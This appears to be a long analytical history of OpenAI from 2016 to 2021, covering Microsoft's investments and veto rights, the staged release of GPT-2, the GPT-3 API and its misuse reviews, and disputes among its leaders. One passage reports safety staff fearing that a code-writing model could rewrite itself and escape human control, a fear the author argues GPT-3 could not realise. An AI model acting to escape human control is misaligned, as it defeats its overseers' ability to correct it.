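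Microsoft took longer to persuade, though it had wanted OpenAI as a customer from the start. Hours after OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Nadella asked colleagues whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part, and complained that Amazon "seems to have sneaked in there." A slide deck from August 2016 listed the attractions as prestige in AI, a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics processors, and access to developers. Microsoft saw OpenAI as good advertising, but the price soon rose. Jason Zander, who rejected the Dota 2 proposal in 2017, told Nadella that he saw the publicity value but would not "take a complete bath to do it."

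By January 2018, an executive handling the account could not find anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal. Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs." Harry Shum, who ran AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and had seen no immediate breakthrough toward AGI. Scott's main argument for continuing was that OpenAI might otherwise move to Amazon and criticize Azure as it left.

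Two things changed his mind. In November 2018, after a dinner with Altman, Scott told Nadella that OpenAI's new structure offered "a commercial vehicle for monetizing Open AI IP," according to the filing that Heath quoted. In June 2019, Scott looked closely at how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models and "got very, very worried," as he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood, the finance chief, calling it a very good explanation of "why I want us to do this."

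Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own," building its AI in-house instead of betting so much on OpenAI. Nadella and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Gates doubted that approach for years, according to a draft chapter of an unpublished book by Nadella.

In 2022, Altman gave Reid Hoffman much of the credit for the agreement, writing that he had been "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done." Hoffman had joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and OpenAI's in March 2019, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of the court papers. He therefore sat on both boards when the companies made their agreement. OpenAI had not said publicly how its conflict rules applied to a director who also sat on an investor's board.

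In public, both companies stressed safety. Nadella promised to keep it "front and center," and Altman said he was excited by how deeply Microsoft shared OpenAI's vision. In the private messages that have been released, Microsoft's executives discussed Google, cloud revenue and returns. Musk's side chose those exhibits, so the absence of safety discussion proves little. But the messages show that, in return for its investment, Microsoft expected models it could put into products soon enough to compete with Google.

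### The veto over Major Decisions

Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on corporate deals, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. That was true of the board, but Microsoft had a different kind of power as a limited partner, which OpenAI described in an internal memo in June 2019.

For Major Decisions, OpenAI Nonprofit needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, with votes weighted by how much money each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so its approval was both necessary and sufficient for a majority.

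If the 85% refers to Microsoft's full $1 billion, the limited partners had contributed about $1.18 billion in total, roughly $176 million of it from partners other than Microsoft. To end Microsoft's veto, the others would have had to raise their total to $1 billion, nearly six times what they had put in. If Microsoft had invested the optional second billion and nobody else had added anything, its share would have risen to about 92%. More money from Microsoft made its veto harder to remove, and OpenAI had few other sources of money on that scale.

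GeekWire reported that Major Decisions included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Provisions like these are common and protect investors from having the business changed into something else, or closed and its assets given away, without their consent. Microsoft could refuse a Major Decision, but it could not force OpenAI to merge or to release a model.

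The right to refuse still proved valuable. When OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation in 2025, Wetter confirmed that the change needed Microsoft's approval. SoftBank's financing depended on the change, so Microsoft could hold up both. Microsoft came out of the negotiations with a stake in the new company and OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services, but gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work.

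### What remained of the assist clause

OpenAI had promised in its Charter that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The 2019 terms gave Microsoft control over some forms of that help and left the nonprofit board in control of others.

| Form of help to a rival | Microsoft's power under the reported 2019 terms |
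|---|---|
| Merging OpenAI LP with the rival | Veto, because it is a merger |
| Closing OpenAI LP and passing on its work | Veto, because it is a dissolution |
| Pooling both groups' work in a new joint company | Probably a veto, if OpenAI LP's structure had to change |
| Training models together on the rival's computers | No known veto, but possibly a breach of Azure's exclusivity |
| Sharing safety research or lending researchers | No known veto |
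| Halting OpenAI's own competing models | No known veto |

The board therefore still had the power to keep the first half of the promise, to stop competing. Investors had accepted that the mission came before their returns. In the term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, OpenAI stated that the directors' duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners." If the board had abandoned a valuable model to help a rival, Microsoft would have had little ground to complain as an investor.

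The second half of the commitment, to start assisting, was weaker. OpenAI had never promised a merger in the Charter, so giving Microsoft a veto over one did not break its wording. But lending some researchers to a rival within two years of AGI is a much smaller step than handing over all of OpenAI's staff, computing and models. A board that wanted to hand over everything would need Microsoft's consent.

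In 2019 Microsoft was unlikely to give it. The organization most likely to trigger the clause was Google DeepMind, which Musk and OpenAI's founders had treated as the leader for years. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI because it was afraid of falling behind Google, and a merger between OpenAI and DeepMind would have handed that investment to Google.

The board also could not stop Microsoft from competing. If OpenAI halted its own work to avoid a race, Microsoft would presumably keep what it had already licensed and could continue developing products from it. This was a small problem if the 2019 terms covered one model, as the lawyers described them, but it grew as Microsoft's licence expanded. OpenAI also still needed money, and Microsoft needed no formal right to refuse further investment if it disliked a decision.

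### What safety-minded staff discovered

After the deal, some safety-minded staff found that Altman had promised Microsoft access to more of OpenAI's technology than they had understood from him, according to *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, which is based largely on interviews. They worried that these commitments would make it much harder to hold back a model that turned out to be unsafe.

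Before the deal, OpenAI could postpone a release whenever its leaders chose, and lose only time or publicity. Once it owed Microsoft a model, postponing could mean breaking a contract. The warning to investors that the mission came before profit might not have helped, because it concerned what Microsoft could demand as a limited partner. The licence and the cloud arrangement belonged to a separate joint development agreement, in which Microsoft was a customer and a supplier.

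Handing over a copy of a model also reduced OpenAI's control over it. OpenAI can cut off an API customer or withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it cannot as easily take back a copy running inside Microsoft's products, where Microsoft's staff decide what is safe enough.

A later incident suggests that the concern was reasonable. By 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review releases. But Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, testified that a test of GPT-4 was released in India without that board's review, and that Altman's failure to disclose it was among the reasons the directors fired him in 2023. The test took place about two years after Anthropic's founders left, so it supports their prediction but is not evidence of their motives.

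Hao's account is evidence for two of the explanations of the departures. The staff objected to a commercial agreement on safety grounds, which fits the view that they lost out to commercialization. But they learned the terms only after the signing, so they had not argued against them and been overruled. They had lost confidence that Altman had described the deal accurately. One member of the group told Hao that they were pragmatic and accepted that OpenAI would raise money and do commercial work, but were uncomfortable that it was trading away something it did not fully understand.

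Hao's account relies on people's recollections, years later, of what Altman had led them to believe, and Altman may have thought he had been clear. The contract terms now public do not show which promise surprised the staff. If the 2019 licence covered only one model, their complaint might have been about future models, the veto, or an assurance left out of the final contract. Dario Amodei has since denied that he left because of the Microsoft deal.

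In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." The trial exhibits show that Altman texted him the next month that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without "many billions of dollars," and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get the money "with the least compromise." He added that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in its products but kept the "autonomy to release our work ourselves."

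Altman's defense of OpenAI's freedom to release its models was a fair answer to Musk, who was complaining that OpenAI had become closed. It did not address the concern Hao described, because the staff were worried about OpenAI's freedom to withhold its models. His message also confirms that Microsoft now had its own copy of OpenAI's best model, which made the staff's worry concrete.

### The second investment, March 2021

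Altman was already considering more money from Microsoft. In late October 2020, two months before OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, he asked Musk for advice about Microsoft's next investment. Microsoft's executives were uneasy about the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI. They discussed it at a meeting that month, and Nadella said they should consider Musk's point of view.

Their unease did not lead to a looser arrangement. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI wanted to do everything it could "to make you all commercially successful" and was happy to move a long way from the draft terms. He wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can," so that it would be keen to invest again soon. An executive courting an investor will naturally write this way, but the message is hard to reconcile with Brockman's July 2019 post, which presented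 licensing as a way for OpenAI to cover its costs without changing its focus.

The companies closed the deal in March 2021 for up to $2 billion. The terms in the table come mainly from Musk's lawyers, as Heath quoted them.

| | July 2019 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion, with an option for a second billion | Up to $2 billion |
| Limit on Microsoft's return | 20 times, or $20 billion | 6 times, or up to $12 billion |
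| Models Microsoft could commercialize | One | Any that OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI |
| Microsoft employees based at OpenAI | Not reported | Up to ten |
| Sharing of product revenue | Not reported | Yes |
| Made public | The same month | January 2023 |

In the second deal, OpenAI gave up a much smaller multiple of each dollar invested, but in return it gave Microsoft far more of its technology. Under the new licence, Microsoft no longer had to negotiate for each model, so OpenAI could not withhold one simply by declining to make a new deal. This was close to the commitment that Hao's sources had feared.

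The widened licence cannot have caused the departures, because Amodei and several colleagues had already left. They could have anticipated it, since the talks began while they were still at OpenAI, but no public record shows whether they knew of the talks or opposed them. Their leaving may also have made it easier for Altman to offer the terms.

In June 2021, Microsoft released GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant and its first product built on OpenAI's technology. Neither company mentioned the additional investment behind it until January 2023, when Microsoft disclosed it while announcing a much larger one. For almost two years, outsiders judging OpenAI's independence therefore knew of only a third of the money Microsoft had committed.

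## From withholding GPT-2 to selling GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Sixteen months later, it launched a commercial service built on GPT-3, a far more capable successor. Several of the people who later founded Anthropic worked on both models and took part in the decision to withhold GPT-2.

### The staged release of GPT-2

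A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. After OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages, the model could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried OpenAI: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. The company published a paper and a small version of the model, but kept back the training data, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about twelve times as many as the public version. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the announcement with four others.

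OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly out of fear of misuse and partly to set an example for other laboratories. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, quotes a senior OpenAI employee it calls Cameron, who had alarmed colleagues by using GPT-2 to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. Cameron said withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing." Staff expected much more powerful models within a few years and wanted laboratories to practise restraint before it mattered. They had also seen Google researchers mention the prospect of generating long, realistic articles, and they wanted OpenAI to shape the discussion first. Clark made a similar case publicly, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

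*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described language researchers' reaction to the decision to withhold GPT-2 as largely negative, with some saying that OpenAI only wanted publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." His institute had adopted a similar policy for its model Grover.

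In May 2019 OpenAI named its policy "staged release." It would publish larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time, studying how people used each one before publishing the next. It also gave selected partners early access to the larger versions.

| 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model could help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
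| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model of this quality |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

When it released the full model, OpenAI cited a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. The August version, which was already public, accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain since May. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no sign of anyone doing so.

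The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe. OpenAI could not monitor how people used downloaded copies, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Waiting past November would have achieved little. Shevlane found that other groups' public versions had overtaken the staged release within four to seven months, because OpenAI's methods were not new and many organizations could afford the computing.

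The episode was still contentious in 2025, when Miles Brundage, who had co-written the GPT-2 announcement and later led policy work at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its safety history by treating that early caution as excessive, according to Fortune (2025). In 2019, OpenAI staff who wanted to hold back a model for safety reasons won the argument, though the company had no customers waiting for it.

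### GPT-3 and its authors

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it with more than 100 times as much computation and around 50 times as much text.

Six of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors later co-founded Anthropic: Tom Brown (listed first), Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei. Amodei was listed last, the position usually given to the senior researcher who supervised the work.

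The paper's main finding was that a user could set GPT-3 a task by describing it and giving a few examples. In one case, the researchers wrote an instruction to translate English into French, gave "sea otter" with its French equivalent, and then wrote "cheese" with nothing after it. GPT-3 predicts the text most likely to come next, which after that pattern is "fromage." Developers usually had to collect data for each task and train earlier models further, but GPT-3 could do this without any change to the model itself. The same model could translate a sentence, correct its grammar or answer a trivia question, depending on the prompt, the text it was given.

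That flexibility made GPT-3 easier to sell and harder to control. Users could request a fake news article as easily as a translation, and readers generally could not tell GPT-3's fake articles from real ones. OpenAI had worried about this use when it withheld GPT-2.

According to Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei argued that the company should enlarge its language models as quickly as possible but not release the result immediately. Some colleagues would have preferred smaller steps, but he wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over other developers. Under his plan, that lead would give OpenAI time for safety work only if the company did not use the time to launch products.

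OpenAI tried to limit the attention GPT-3 received. Cameron told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper by some months and deliberately made it "really big, dull." It also gave little prominence to examples of GPT-3's writing and published no blog post about the paper. Connor Leahy, a researcher who later tried to build an open version of GPT-3, thought these measures missed the main danger. The paper showed everyone that making language models much larger worked, and he called that possibly "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever." If he was right, much of the harm came from research that Anthropic's future founders had led, before OpenAI sold anything.

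### The API as a system of control

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, the API, and began selling access to GPT-3 without handing over the model. The API started as a private beta, a trial for approved customers that was free for two months, and others could join a waiting list, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Reddit was exploring whether the API could help moderate posts. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) reported that other early testers included Casetext, a legal technology company, and Latitude, which made the text adventure game AI Dungeon.

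In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalization or "astroturfing" (faking a grassroots campaign). By September it had added a fuller account of its rules. Customers could experiment once they had access, but had to pass a "production review" before offering an application to the public. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the customer would deal with misuse.

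An open-ended application lets users quickly generate large amounts of text from almost any prompt. A constrained application limits what users can ask for or what happens to the reply. A customer could add constraints by having a person check the output, requiring users to log in, filtering content, capping the length of replies or limiting the system to one subject.

An online shop might want GPT-3 to draft answers to customers' questions, with an employee editing each one before sending it. Another company might want a public website that passes any visitor's prompt straight to GPT-3 and returns whatever it writes.

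| Review question | Shop's support tool | Unrestricted text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a supported use? | Probably, since the purpose is specific | Unclear, since visitors decide the purpose |
| How open-ended is it? | The shop writes the prompt and limits answers to its products | Visitors can ask for anything at any length |
| How risky is it? | A wrong answer about a refund | Spam, fake reviews or propaganda in bulk |
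| How will the company handle misuse? | Employees read every draft | It has no plan beyond OpenAI's own checks |
| Who will use it? | Trained employees with accounts | Anyone, possibly anonymously |

If 20 employees each approve 100 answers a day, the shop sends 2,000 messages a day, and a person has read every one. By early 2022, $100 bought roughly a million words from the largest model, enough for about 10,000 posts of 100 words each. The unrestricted site could generate all of them without anyone reading them. The company running the site would also be giving its visitors the access that OpenAI had tried to limit to approved customers.

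OpenAI kept checking applications after approving them. Its staff sometimes asked a customer for a test account and tried to misuse the application. They could also check automatically that an application still began each request with the agreed prompt, and they built software to flag political content.

### Three reasons, and a test of the safety one

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing GPT-3 openly. Revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The model was so large and expensive to run that few organizations except big companies could have used a downloaded copy. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, which it could not do once people had their own copies.

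The argument that most users couldn't run a model as large as GPT-3 was sound. When Leahy's group released a much smaller open model, users complained that they couldn't run it, and he estimated that the hardware for GPT-3 itself would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. For most small companies and academics, a hosted model was easier to use than a free one they had to run themselves.

The safety reason is also well supported. OpenAI could only choose whether to publish each version of GPT-2, but with the API it could allow a translation service, refuse a spam service built on the same model, and reverse a decision that turned out badly. It had also learned from GPT-2 how hard it is to detect machine-written text after release. In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. A detector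 that misjudged 5% of human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. Cutting off an abuser's access to the API avoids much of that problem.

But this control works only while nobody offers an equivalent model without restrictions. Because GPT-3 was expensive to train, an unrestricted equivalent took longer to appear than one for GPT-2 had. Cameron had described OpenAI's head start as "a year, at best." In February 2022, almost two years after the paper, Leahy's group released an open model with 20 billion parameters, still about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

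AI Dungeon tested OpenAI's control over its customers. In April 2021, OpenAI's monitoring found that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's developer, Latitude, to add a filter, and Latitude did, though players complained that it blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop." OpenAI could detect abuse and force a change, which would have been impossible with a downloaded model. But it caught the abuse some ten months after the API's launch, even though Latitude had been one of the first testers and AI Dungeon was an open-ended application by OpenAI's own definition, because players could take a story almost anywhere.

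Other misuse is harder to see. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, persuaded a doctoral student with access to GPT-3 to run prompts for him. For two weeks he posted the model's self-help articles online as if a person had written them, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped by choice. A self-help article looks harmless on OpenAI's servers, because the deception lay in where Porr posted it and in his not saying that GPT-3 had written it.

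Selling access also gave OpenAI reasons to be less strict. As Shevlane points out, banning a use that OpenAI had previously allowed would disrupt the companies that had built businesses on it. OpenAI also needed people to know about its product, which conflicted with the effort to keep GPT-3 quiet. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July 2020, nearly two months after the paper came out, when early users were sharing demonstrations of the model writing software. Altman wrote that the hype was "way too much," but the launch had done more to create it than the paper had. Staff who feared a race between laboratories saw this hype as harmful, and production reviews could not prevent it.

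Safety and revenue both favoured keeping the model on OpenAI's servers, so the choice of an API over open release is weak evidence of which mattered more. Better evidence comes from cases where caution loses OpenAI money, such as turning away a good customer or postponing a launch. OpenAI chose caution in the AI Dungeon case, though few companies would have done otherwise after finding sexual material about children.

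### What OpenAI had said about products

In March 2019, OpenAI ruled out commercial products for the time being. TechTalks later recalled that Altman told an interviewer that May, "We have no current plans to make revenue." In July, OpenAI still thought a product would change its focus. In June 2020, when it launched its API, it wrote that the API had "pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology."

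OpenAI had reversed its argument about focus in less than a year. A reasonable defence is that a product in 2019 would probably have required a team to build something for one market, such as medical transcription, whereas GPT-3 could do many jobs through one interface. Customers could build the specialized products while OpenAI improved the general model. Still, OpenAI now had to review applications, support customers and keep a service running, and in 2019 it had presented avoiding that kind of work as an advantage.

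Cameron's account of how the API began is more revealing than the public explanations. Early in 2020, researchers built an internal version to let more colleagues experiment with OpenAI's large models. Staff soon realized that it might be good enough to sell. "We had this Microsoft agreement," Cameron told Shevlane, and the company had "a slight incentive to try and make some money." Showing that it could make money would also help its relationship with Microsoft. On this account, the product grew out of research, and the 2019 investment gave OpenAI a reason to sell it. The word "slight" suggests that Microsoft did not force the decision.

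OpenAI could also afford GPT-3. One estimate put a single training run at $4.6 million or more, less than half of one percent of Microsoft's $1 billion. Salaries, failed experiments and later models would cost far more, so OpenAI did need income, but that need did not require a launch in June 2020. Altman gave a broader explanation, telling Vanian that OpenAI could learn how useful its technology was by selling it, and that he doubted it could succeed in its mission "without doing things like this along the way."

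### Objections inside OpenAI

There is little public record of internal objections to the launch, and much of it is second-hand. According to SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, the safety team worried about how well GPT-3 wrote code, fearing that a program with this skill could rewrite itself and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API anyway. Afterwards the team kept asking for tighter controls but was "largely overruled."

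This is the closest match so far to what the commercialization explanation requires, which is that safety-minded staff asked for something specific before they left and OpenAI refused. But the summary does not identify who opposed the launch, who overruled them, or which controls they wanted. It also calls Dario Amodei the head of safety, when he was vice president of research. Its account of Hao's chapter on OpenAI's commercial turn, "Dawn of Commerce," mainly covers 2021 and later, after Amodei had left.

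GPT-3 could not have rewritten itself, because it answered one prompt at a time and had no access to its own parameters. The fear about code makes more sense as a worry about its successors, and about a company getting used to selling each new model soon after building it. That would fit Amodei's reported plan to build quickly and release slowly. OpenAI opened the API about two weeks after publishing the GPT-3 paper, but had taken nine months to release all of GPT-2. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI had studied GPT-3 privately for months and kept control of it after launch.

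A member of OpenAI's policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, described the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2." Staff had wanted to study how people used a model before giving up control of it, and the API let them do that better than staged release had. Someone worried mainly about misuse, such as spam and propaganda, could welcome the launch even as a colleague who feared a race to AGI opposed it.

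Amodei and Brockman were fighting over control of the language project, according to The Decoder's summary of Hagey's reporting, so the dispute over launching GPT-3 could also have been about who had the right to decide. When Shevlane finished his thesis in 2022, the safety researchers who had left in late 2020 had not publicly criticized OpenAI. But outsiders had concluded that commercial pressure drove them away, and usually cited the API as an example.

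### The licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. The word "exclusively" confused people because OpenAI was still selling access to the same model, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) noted the tension. OpenAI (2020) said that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its own products and services and that nothing would change for customers of the API, which had received tens of thousands of applications.

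The two statements are compatible if Microsoft's exclusive right was to the model itself. Another technology company could then apply to use GPT-3 through the API, under OpenAI's rules, but could not license a copy to run on its own computers. OpenAI gave up the chance to sell such a licence to anyone else but kept its direct business with developers.

The licence also weakened OpenAI's safety argument for the API, because Microsoft now had its own copy. OpenAI did not say whether Microsoft's products would have to pass the production review. But Microsoft was a large company with a reputation to protect, and so a much safer holder than the general public.

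This deal prompted Musk's complaint about capture. In the same post, two days after the announcement, he wrote that it seemed "like the opposite of open," as CNN (2020) reported. He was right that OpenAI had become less open, since anyone could download GPT-2 but nobody outside the two companies could download GPT-3. But OpenAI had chosen to restrict GPT-3 in June, when it launched the API, and the licence did not remove anyone's existing access.

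His charge of capture overstated this deal, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-3 to its own customers and set the rules for them. But OpenAI had given Microsoft, its largest investor, the means to compete with it. Altman had hoped in June that Microsoft's sales staff would eventually help sell the API, but by late September Microsoft could build GPT-3 into its own products and sell those instead.

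## Disputes among OpenAI's leaders, 2016–2020

By the time OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020, its leaders had been quarrelling for three years, mostly about things other than Microsoft or customers. The fullest account is Hagey's March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*. She does not name her sources, and she quotes only one internal document from those years, an email from Altman to the board.

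The journalist Kevin Roose published a second account in *The Atlantic* in September 2026, after interviewing more than 150 people for a book and obtaining internal emails and chat logs. Two Chinese-language articles summarize it, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). Sworn testimony from the Musk case covers only a few of the episodes.

### Secrecy, layoffs and a sale to governments

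The first known disagreement came before Dario Amodei joined OpenAI. In early 2016 he lived in a group house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Karnofsky. Brockman, who knew Daniela from Stripe, often visited. He had already failed to recruit Dario for OpenAI's founding team.

Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky once argued about the right way to build AI. Brockman thought that if the technology was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the most bullish forecasts. Amodei wanted to tell the government first about sensitive subjects, such as how fast AI was developing.

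This was a disagreement about safety, and nobody stood to gain money or rank from it. Brockman came away believing the other two did not want the public to know what was happening at the frontier of AI. Years later he decided that the exchange had shown a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindsight probably made that difference seem greater to him, since Amodei had argued about whom to tell first and has since become one of the most outspoken public figures on the effects of AI. But Amodei's reported plan for GPT-3, to build it quickly and hold back its release, followed a similar logic.

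Amodei and Brockman remained friends after the argument. Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, and the two stayed up late training AI agents to play video games. The 2017 layoffs did more damage. Universe, an early project to train agents to use games and computers as people do, was floundering. Musk, then the main donor, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 employees, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei watched his colleagues go one by one and thought the layoffs were needlessly cruel.

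OpenAI was growing at the time. Its tax returns, which are among the court exhibits The Verge described, list 52 employees for 2016 and 99 for 2017. This growth may help explain why the cuts seemed unnecessary to Amodei. His complaint was about how OpenAI's leaders treated people, and Hagey's sources do not connect it with safety. Brockman and Sutskever lost the staff's confidence over the list, although Musk had asked for it.

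In the autumn of 2017 Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, who gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on international coordination. The adviser suggested that a nonprofit laboratory could coordinate AI companies with one another, and later with the US government, as a step toward an international regime for advanced AI. According to Hagey, this gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilize the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei thought selling AGI to them would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

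Brockman had been thinking about governments before the presentation. In July 2017, he listed a "government project" among OpenAI's future stages in reply to an email from Musk, who had warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. At least in that exchange, the concern was security, and neither man mentioned a sale.

Five sources described the "Countries Plan" to Roose. In the version 龙 relays, Brockman and Sutskever proposed auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI among the United States and other major powers. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money to build it. 量子位 adds that the plan began as a consortium of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits, and later became a contest in which they would pay for priority access.

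Amodei's objections fit the auction better than a sale to all the nuclear powers at once. An auction gives each power a reason to outbid the others, whereas selling to all of them is at least an attempt to stop any from getting ahead. In December 2017 Amodei wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

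OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. If so, it is unclear what Amodei was objecting to, though executives can discuss an idea at length without the company formally considering it. His email is strong evidence because he wrote it at the time, three years before he had a rival company to promote. It shows that he opposed a way of raising money because he thought it was dangerous.

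He also got what he wanted, because OpenAI never carried out the plan. According to 龙, OpenAI's leaders shelved it once Microsoft became involved. The commercial deal with Microsoft, which later troubled safety-minded staff, therefore replaced a source of money that Amodei had considered morally repugnant.

### Altman's two promises

When Musk left in early 2018, Altman took over. He met Amodei, and the two agreed that employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Soon afterwards, in a meeting about who would report to whom, Brockman mentioned another promise. Altman had assured Brockman and Sutskever that they would have the power to dismiss him if they became unhappy with his work.

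The promises were technically compatible, because Brockman and Sutskever could have had the power to remove Altman without running anything themselves. But anyone who can fire the chief executive has a great deal of influence over him, and Amodei had said he would stay only if they did not lead the laboratory. Amodei felt that Altman had misled him.

Altman had reason to reassure the other two. In September 2017 they had told him that they could not fully trust his judgments, and had told Musk that they would make themselves "easily firable" if he kept working with them. Offering to be removable himself was an obvious way for Altman to answer their doubts.

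That same month Zilis wrote to Musk that Altman, in turn, had "lost a lot of trust" in Brockman and Sutskever during the negotiations and had found their messages inconsistent and "childish at times." Altman planned to take ten days away from OpenAI to think about how much he trusted them and wanted to work with them. He may well have been sincere when he agreed with Amodei a few months later that the staff had lost faith in the pair. He may have believed what he told each side and still left them with incompatible ideas of who held power.

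Trust was the main issue in this dispute, though the promises were about power. The evidence for the promises comes from Hagey's unnamed sources. The court exhibits support the background, but Zilis was reporting Altman's feelings second-hand.

### Brockman and the language project

The next dispute was over Brockman's involvement in research. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Amodei, who was research director by then, did not want him involved at all. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei on his behalf.

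Daniela Amodei, who led the language project with Radford, told Brockman that he could not work on it. When Altman asked her whether there was any way to include Brockman, she offered to step down. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another solution. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Dario Amodei gave many reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified and felt that senior executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

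By this time people at OpenAI called Amodei's circle "the pandas," after the costume he wore to his sister's wedding. The fight was about power. Hagey reports only one of his reasons, which concerned personalities, and her sources for the whole episode are unnamed. Safety might have been another reason, because whoever ran the project could influence how fast the models grew. But the pandas won, and shut a co-founder out of what became the company's most important research. That is hard to reconcile with the view that safety-minded staff lost ground steadily from the start.

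### Credit, and the email to the board

Amodei often felt he did not get proper recognition. He told people that Altman played down his role, and it annoyed him that Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast though Brockman had contributed less to it than he had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, he learned that Brockman and Altman were about to meet Barack Obama, and he was angry that they had not told him.

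Amodei had a serious claim to credit for the idea that machine intelligence depends on scale. He argued for it in *Big Blob of Compute*, a 26-page internal essay he wrote in 2017, which 龙 says turned OpenAI toward large language models. Sutskever could also claim the idea, because he had made a similar case for large experiments in an email in June 2017.

In 2019 Amodei asked for a promotion to vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November he emailed the board the terms. Amodei would report directly to Altman and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Amodei had promised "not to denigrate projects" that he did not believe in but colleagues wanted to pursue.

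This email is the best evidence that credit mattered, since Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought equal publicity important enough to mention to the board. It also gives some of his side of the conflict, as he evidently believed that Amodei had been disparaging colleagues' work. Hagey does not identify the projects, so Amodei might have thought them dangerous, commercially minded or bad science.

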